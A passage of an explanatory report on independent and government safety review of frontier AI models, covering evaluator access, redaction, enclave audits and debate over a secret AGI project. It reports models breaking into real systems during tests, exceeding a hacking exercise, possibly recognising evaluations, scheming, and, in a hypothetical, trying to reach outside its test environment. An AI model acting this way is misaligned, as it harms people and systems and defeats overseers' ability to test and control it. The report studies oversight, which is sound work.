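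METR then got much closer access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about fifteen interviews to learn how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

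In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. From one indicator in the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it made the company sound further from the threshold than its own figures indicated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

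Preparing for an audit can also turn up problems before the auditor arrives. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems. In August its staff were gathering transcripts for METR when they noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

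### Who may redact, delay or publish

A reviewer with excellent access may still be unable to publish the findings. Companies have tried several arrangements, all of them voluntary.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic went further in October, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members got company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

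On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms differ from one assessor to another:

| Review | What the reviewer may see | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Each company's most capable internal models, with their reasoning, and other private information | Companies could redact their own information or quietly drop out, but could not block the final report |
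| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Anthropic could redact or veto anything, and did neither |
| METR inside Anthropic | Internal tools and systems | Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can say when this affects its findings |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
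| Transluce inside OpenAI | A handful of models, their reasoning, and selected tests | The same kind of redaction, and nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR inside OpenAI | Versions of a model and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's general terms |
| Goodfire inside OpenAI | The internal workings of models | OpenAI's general terms, with findings mainly for its own researchers |

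METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR's reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that evidence was missing, and list in general terms what it could and couldn't discuss.

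Apollo has a similar right at OpenAI. Its staff may interview employees but can't publish what they learn from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Classified programs could copy this part of the arrangement fairly easily by letting a cleared reviewer state publicly that redactions had removed evidence important to the conclusion, without revealing the evidence.

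Transluce will have six weeks inside OpenAI, starting in early December 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this is not "employee-level" access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and will decide whether to grant any request for more access, though Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The full findings, including those on internal models, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. For a classified program, a congressional committee could receive the full findings. Mowshowitz welcomes the four assessments but argues that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

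None of the reviewers can order a company to do anything, and they need its goodwill to be invited back. METR acknowledged this after its pilot. It had let companies withdraw silently, rarely fought over redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly defend and didn't need. METR stands by its conclusions. It takes no payment from Anthropic for its work there, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI. This removes one source of pressure, but both reviewers still need the companies to invite them.

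Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on evaluators' verdicts at all. She argues that the science of how AI might escape human control is so young that outside scientists need to see and judge the evidence. Otherwise, she says, nobody can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Her argument is hard to answer for a classified program, where the public might get only a verdict. The best substitute for outside review is probably a second cleared team that reviews the same evidence separately to check the first team's judgment.

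### Governments as testers

Governments also test companies' models, and each side may keep secrets from the other during the tests. The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI).

Most of what these auditors have published concerns ordinary security flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the weaknesses could have let an attacker take over the session about half the time. CAISI reported them to OpenAI, which fixed them within one business day, and the public got a summary afterward. Secrecy worked well here because it was brief and OpenAI, which could fix the problem, had all the details.

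Testing AI models for nuclear risks is different because the developer isn't allowed to know everything. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American nuclear weapons program, has tested Anthropic's models since 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a bomb. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, says the agency shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" with the company, which doesn't publish the results. Anthropic's engineers therefore have to fix any problems without knowing all the details.

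NNSA and Anthropic found a partial way around this. NNSA drew up a list of warning signs in conversations about nuclear technology, at a level of secrecy that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations and build a classifier that separates dangerous questions from harmless ones. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests. Outsiders can't check whether the list covers the right dangers.

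| Test | What the developer gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent | Enough detail to fix the flaws | A summary after the repair |
| NNSA's nuclear tests of Claude | Overall scores and guidance | Confirmation that the tests take place, and a figure for the classifier |
| AISI's cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5 | Transcripts of the problem runs | An incident report and two later analyses |

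The British case shows how much a government tester can publish when the material isn't classified. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off and internet access left on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI disclosed the incident in August 2026, although it reflected badly on its own precautions as well as on the model. AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis in October.

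Much less is public about American tests in classified settings. In November 2024 CAISI's predecessor set up a task force with the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and others to test AI models for national security risks, but little is public about its findings. In all of these tests the government inspects a company's model, so they don't show whether an outsider could inspect a government's own model, which would require the government to share secrets with the outsider.

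### Testing a model without seeing it

A secure enclave might let an auditor test a model that its owner won't show to anyone. It is a protected area inside a computer chip. Data in it stays encrypted in the computer's memory, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. An audit could work like this:

1. The auditor and the agency agree on a program that will run the test, and on exactly what result it may release, such as a score.
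2. The agency encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test questions. Neither gives the other a key.
3. The computer loads the agreed program into the enclave. The chip produces a signed statement containing a cryptographic fingerprint of that program.
4. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the program it agreed to. If it does, each sends its key directly to the enclave.
5. The enclave decrypts the model and the questions, runs the test and scores the answers.
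6. It releases the agreed result, signed so that others can verify where it came from, and erases the rest.

The agency can't train the model on the questions because it never learns them, and the auditor never sees the model or its answers. This arrangement could suit a test whose questions are also secret, such as one on nuclear weapons.

Small trials suggest that such audits are technically feasible. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with AISI and Anthropic that used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of a secret model and public biology questions in place of a secret test. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside an enclave. Neither trial involved a secret frontier model, so they don't show whether such an audit would find a danger that the developer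 had missed.

In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from enclaves on recent Intel and AMD processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the agency would normally have in an audit of a classified system, so a dishonest agency could forge a result. To prevent this, the auditor might insist on a machine in a neutral building with guards from both sides.

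### Questions nobody agreed to ask

A fixed test covers only the questions chosen in advance. If the fourth team in the 2025 experiment had agreed beforehand to ask the model whether it had a hidden aim, the enclave would have returned a reassuring score. That team failed even though it could follow up on strange replies, which an auditor who receives only a score would never see.

A clean result is also weak evidence about rare failures, as it was for nuclear weapons accidents. Suppose a model gets through 300 test questions without a dangerous answer. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is:

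(1 − p)^300

The probability of a perfect score falls to 5 percent when the failure rate, p, is about 0.01. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 1 percent, or about 100 failures a day in a system that handles 10,000 requests a day. This limit holds only if real requests resemble the test questions, and an enemy looking for a weakness would choose requests that don't.

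Models that recognize a test are a harder problem. AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than the other models they tried in the hacking exercise. They disagreed about why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The cause could be better training, or the newer models could have noticed that they were being evaluated. Two expert teams could not settle this with the transcripts, and an auditor who received only a score from an enclave would have no way to raise the question.

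Reading a model's reasoning helps for now, because a model that suspects it is being tested sometimes writes this down. It may not help for long. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

An auditor could run a more flexible audit inside an enclave, using an AI investigator like the one in *AuditBench* to question the model for hours, read its reasoning and search its training data. Only a short finding would leave the enclave, after the agency had checked it for secrets. The agency could also supply records of real requests to replay, which would be harder for a model to tell from actual use. But the agency would choose the records, and it could use the check for secrets to remove unfavorable results.

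Even that audit would cover only the model. METR learned about Anthropic's monitoring from internal documents and about its research partly from interviews, and no test of a model would have revealed either. An auditor would also need to know that the model in the enclave is the one soldiers or analysts use. The same signed fingerprints could show this if the agency ran its working copy in an enclave too, but every update would require a new audit.

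## Arguments over safety review in a secret frontier AI project

The debate about safety review in a secret frontier AI project relies on forecasts, historical comparisons and proposals. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at all mental work, and superintelligence, which would be far better than people.

### The case for a secret project

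In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had recently fired, predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence. In "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*, he expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site by about 2027 or 2028, probably under something like a defense contract.

Aschenbrenner's first reason for favoring a government project was the risk of theft. He argued that without the intelligence agencies' protection, China could copy an American model's weights, making the developer's safety precautions useless. He also thought superintelligence would be a weapon, which elected governments should control instead of company executives. Finally, he argued that companies racing one another can't easily "spend some of our lead" on safety, while a single project could delay its next training run by three months if the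 test results looked worrying. He wasn't confident that a government would handle this well, only that it would do better than the companies.

Others soon made similar proposals, mainly as a way to beat China. In late 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Gibbons). The think tank SCSP urged "moonshot" programs in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. An article in the Hamiltonian Journal proposed expanding the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that builds AI tools for scientists, into a national AGI partnership with companies.

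In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) gave much more thought to oversight. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and concluded that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, though many of their sources are anonymous. They want a national project to be able to halt if there is a serious security breach, the AI looks too hard to control, or oversight is failing. They also accept that checks take time and that only a small group can know the facts behind major decisions.

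Secrecy could also help the government handle dangerous findings. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* points out that the government has classified intelligence that no company can replicate. A cleared team could therefore recognize that a model had worked out a real weapons secret. But a dangerous model doesn't have to come from a secret project to be kept from the public. Anthropic held back its Mythos model and gave it only to selected companies and organizations, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

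The project Aschenbrenner predicted has not appeared so far. Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that by May 2026 the companies had not merged and Congress had not provided the trillions of dollars Aschenbrenner expected. The Cairo Review describes "soft nationalization," in which companies stay private while the government gains more say over their models.

### The case against it

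Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, made the most direct argument against secrecy in April 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects that only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the newest models were safe, and that a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. He also expects that the White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts, because each one might leak.

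Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because it would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind partly because he thinks they are already racing about as hard as they can, and partly because he expects China to find out anyway. He notes that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

Harris and Harris also believe that China is spying successfully, but they conclude that the government should lock down the research. The disagreement is largely about whether better security would work. Secrecy could preserve an American lead if it did, but would otherwise mainly shut out American critics. Security may work better for some secrets than others, since stealing a model's weights is harder than learning that the model exists.

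In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one Western project with several. They worry most about concentrated power. If all the leading researchers worked for one project, fewer people outside it would have the skill or motive to expose misconduct. Its leaders could also more easily make a model secretly loyal to them. They doubt that one project would slow down when it mattered, because a government that had justified it as a race against China would find pausing politically hard. A single project might also provoke more serious attempts at theft. Their best guess is that centralization is "probably net bad," but they are very uncertain.

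Gibbons compares company heads who decide whether to release powerful models with the president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. The comparison supports requiring more than one person's approval for major AI decisions. It doesn't favor companies over the government, because a national project could move the same power from a chief executive to a president.

A secret project would also lose much of its contact with outside safety research. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how regulators get no user complaints, independent research or scrutiny from competitors when a company uses a model only internally. The company may also run the model with fewer safeguards and let it change code or start training runs. California and New York require regular summaries of the risks from such use, but neither state has an independent way to verify them.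 State laws like these probably wouldn't bind a secret federal project.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues are especially concerned about "scheming," in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. If a company used such a model to do AI research, the model could influence later models. The paper is about companies, but they say most of their concerns would also apply if companies merged with a government project. Researchers on such a project could still read published safety research. But outside scientists couldn't test their methods on the project's models, so the project's researchers would have to repeat much of that work themselves.

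Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, objects that such a project would probably create an intelligence nobody could control. He accused the commission that recommended the project of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. That accusation goes too far, because researchers still dispute whether AGI can be controlled, though Harris and Harris concede that superintelligence may be uncontrollable.

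Some proposals would involve the government without making the whole project secret. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning failed AI companies into national laboratories under democratic control. An article in Lawfare argues for the Apollo moon program as a model. Apollo was public and civilian and took about the same share of national income each year as the Manhattan Project. The think tank IFP recommends testing ways to protect model weights in a government facility, which would address theft without hiding the rest of the work. Supporters of a fully secret project therefore need to explain why even its safety rules and general results must be kept from the public.

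### Whether secrecy defeats review

Kokotajlo's essay contains most of a broader argument that a secret project can't have an effective safety review. It has three premises:

1. Safety review works only if people independent of the project criticize it.
2. To find the important flaws, the critics must be numerous and well informed.
3. Secrecy keeps the number of well-informed people small.

The first premise is reasonable for frontier AI but too strong as a universal rule, since it has at least one famous counterexample. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations in secret and correctly concluded that it wouldn't. But they could calculate the answer from known physics. As Kokotajlo points out, nobody has comparable laws for predicting what aims a model will acquire in training. An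 AI project therefore has to rely on judgment, which is less trustworthy when it comes from people who want the project to succeed.

The second premise is weaker. The Drell panel had only three members when it found serious problems with nuclear warheads, and small teams with good access found the hidden aim planted in a language model. Whether numbers matter depends on how hard the flaw is to see. Suppose each reviewer has the same chance, q, of noticing a flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n reviewers notices it is:

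1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 10 percent, 30 reviewers have about a 96 percent chance of catching the flaw, so adding more would change little. If q is 1 percent, 30 reviewers have only a 26 percent chance, while 300 have about 95 percent. A small cleared team may therefore be enough for the flaws that experts expect, but a larger group is much more likely to catch an obscure one.

A project with too few cleared reviewers might use AI to add more review, since it could run thousands of copies of an automated auditor without giving anyone a clearance. But copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, so their reviews would not be independent. If the auditor were closely related to the model under review, it might share that model's flaws or even help hide them.

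The third premise depends on what is secret. Roughly four million Americans are cleared for classified information, but the need-to-know rule would keep nearly all of them from reviewing a secret project, and few would have the right expertise. If the government protected only the weights and the most dangerous findings, many more people could criticize the rest. AI Futures Project proposes a similar compromise, in which developers publish their models' abilities and their safety arguments but keep the weights from terrorists. Kokotajlo admits that some hostile groups would then learn things sooner than they otherwise would.

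Secrecy makes review worse but not impossible. A defender of a secret project can also fairly object to comparing it with fully open research, because companies keep secrets too. Kokotajlo guesses that they typically announce a new ability three to nine months after a model first has it. The evaluators now working inside AI companies also can't order those companies to stop. Congress could give a secret project's board that power through a legal veto, but the board could use it only against dangers it knew about.

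### Why the weakest step matters most

A review that prevents harm has to succeed at several steps in a row. The project must reach the reviewer, the reviewer must get the relevant facts and recognize the danger, and the objection must hold against pressure to continue. If p₁ to p₄ are the chances of success at these steps, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance of stopping a defect is:

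P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

If each of the four chances is 0.9, their product is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, so roughly one defect in three gets through even though each step usually works. If extra secrecy cuts the chance that the project reaches the reviewer to 0.5, the product falls to 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 0.36.

An obvious remedy is a second board. If it reads the same file as the first, however, it can help only with recognizing the danger. Two boards that each recognize a danger 90 percent of the time, independently of each other, miss it together only 1 percent of the time. The overall chance still rises only slightly:

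| Arrangement | Chance of stopping the defect |
|---|---|
| All four steps at 0.9 | 0.66 |
| First step cut to 0.5 | 0.36 |
| First step at 0.5, plus a second board with the same file | 0.40 |
| First step at 0.5, plus another route that catches half of the missed projects | 0.55 |

The other option might be an inspector who can search for projects without being invited. This would help more than the second board because finding the projects is the weakest step.

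Even 0.40 is probably too optimistic, since boards with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected about 6 megatons, but it released 15, mainly because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout made islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill. A second board that made the same assumption would have approved the same estimate. A second board would be more useful if it could interview staff and run its own tests.

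These probabilities are invented, and the model is much simpler than a real review. An agency that avoids review may also withhold facts from reviewers who gain access, so a low chance at one step may come with low chances at others. If a project faced four independent reviews, each with a 0.36 chance of stopping a defect, together they would stop about 84 percent of defects, but officials who hid the project from the first reviewer would probably hide it from the others. The model also ignores false alarms, which delay safe work, and any improvement in engineers' behavior when they expect a review.

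### One training run, from approval to deployment

Suppose that in 2028 a secret project at an Energy Department laboratory wants to train a model with four times the computing power of its last one. The most detailed plan for overseeing such a run comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, who takes no position on whether the project should exist. The table combines that plan with ideas from Stix and colleagues and from Kokotajlo:

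| Stage | Who reviews | Who can halt | Who is told | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | A board of technical experts | The board | Project leaders and designated White House officials | Delay before there are any results |
| During training | Internal auditors and a risk team | Any staff member, briefly, or the president | The board and the White House, within hours if the threat is credible | False alarms and sabotage |
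| After initial training | The board, using the risk team's estimate | The board | The same people, and a special inspector general | Time for tests, and more people with access |
| Before internal use | The board, and perhaps thousands of outside researchers | The board | Cleared staff and agencies, and perhaps the public | The greatest leak risk |
| Before the model gets more access | The board | The board | Project leaders and auditors | A further delay for each request |
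| Military or intelligence use | Mostly left open | The president and agency heads | Mostly left open | Depends on how many people must approve |

Before training starts, the engineers present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system will be safe. The board must approve it by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models far beyond today's, and so expects pauses. The project might therefore stop indefinitely at the first vote, which a government that believed it was in a race would find hard to accept.

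One model for the board's membership is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which had already lost its quorum when Hastings-Woodhouse's report appeared. The AI board could be more resilient because the project couldn't proceed without its votes, which would give the president a reason to fill empty seats, but also a reason to choose members who would vote yes. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, which would at least require the White House to tell some senators that the project existed.

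Suppose that one night during training, an engineer sees the model trying to reach a computer outside its test environment. The engineer asks a designated colleague to stop the run, and the colleague does so without anyone else's approval. While on duty, the colleague has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The engineer then has about an hour to justify the halt to the auditors and the risk team. If the threat is credible, the board and a senior White House official hear about it within several more hours.

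Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modeling the urgent message on CRITIC, a government system for warning the president of threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

A spy or an unhappy employee could misuse the power to halt work. A one-hour halt each week would use up about 0.6 percent of the running time, plus the time needed to restart. Alternatively, staff could request a halt and the auditors could decide quickly. That would reduce sabotage but might be too slow in a real emergency.

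After initial training, a separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe if work continues. A special inspector general with technical staff would check whether the safety methods work. Harris and Harris say overseers must talk constantly and directly to researchers, because AI companies' policy staff often filter what officials hear. A researcher who disagrees with the project's leaders could take the dispute to an expert panel and try to stay anonymous by sending a representative.

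The proposals differ most on what should happen before a developer uses a model internally. Stix and colleagues want the developer to write a system card, which describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, before its staff use the model. Only selected employees and agencies would need to see the card. AI Futures Project wants a public safety case and monitored access for at least 10,000 outside researchers.

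If each person with access had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking something important in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 0.3 percent with 30 people and about 63 percent with 10,000. But the outside researchers would see only the model's answers, so most of their leaks would do much less damage than a theft of its weights. Kokotajlo would want much of that information public anyway.

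Even a good decision at this stage goes out of date quickly. Kwon and Casper point out that developers can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to other systems, without the fixed versions that customers usually expect. The project would therefore need to return to the board whenever it gave the model more power, such as internet access.

The board's authority mostly ends when the military or an intelligence agency wants to use the finished model. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board's authority as far as possible to technical safety, so that a few experts don't end up making foreign policy. This limit leaves out ethics review almost entirely. Harris and Harris ask how many people should have to approve major decisions but don't give a number.

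Current American policy on commercial models is much weaker than these plans. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, the NSA runs classified tests of advanced models, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains. Companies can voluntarily give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. The order disclaims any authority to require a license or advance approval, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, so it gives the NSA no power to halt a model that fails.

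In 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, because it believed someone had found a way around the safeguards. According to The Cairo Review, the government gave no evidence or specifics, and Anthropic maintained that the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. Outsiders could see this dispute because Fable 5 was a public product. If the same disagreement arose inside a secret project, the public might never learn that anyone had objected.
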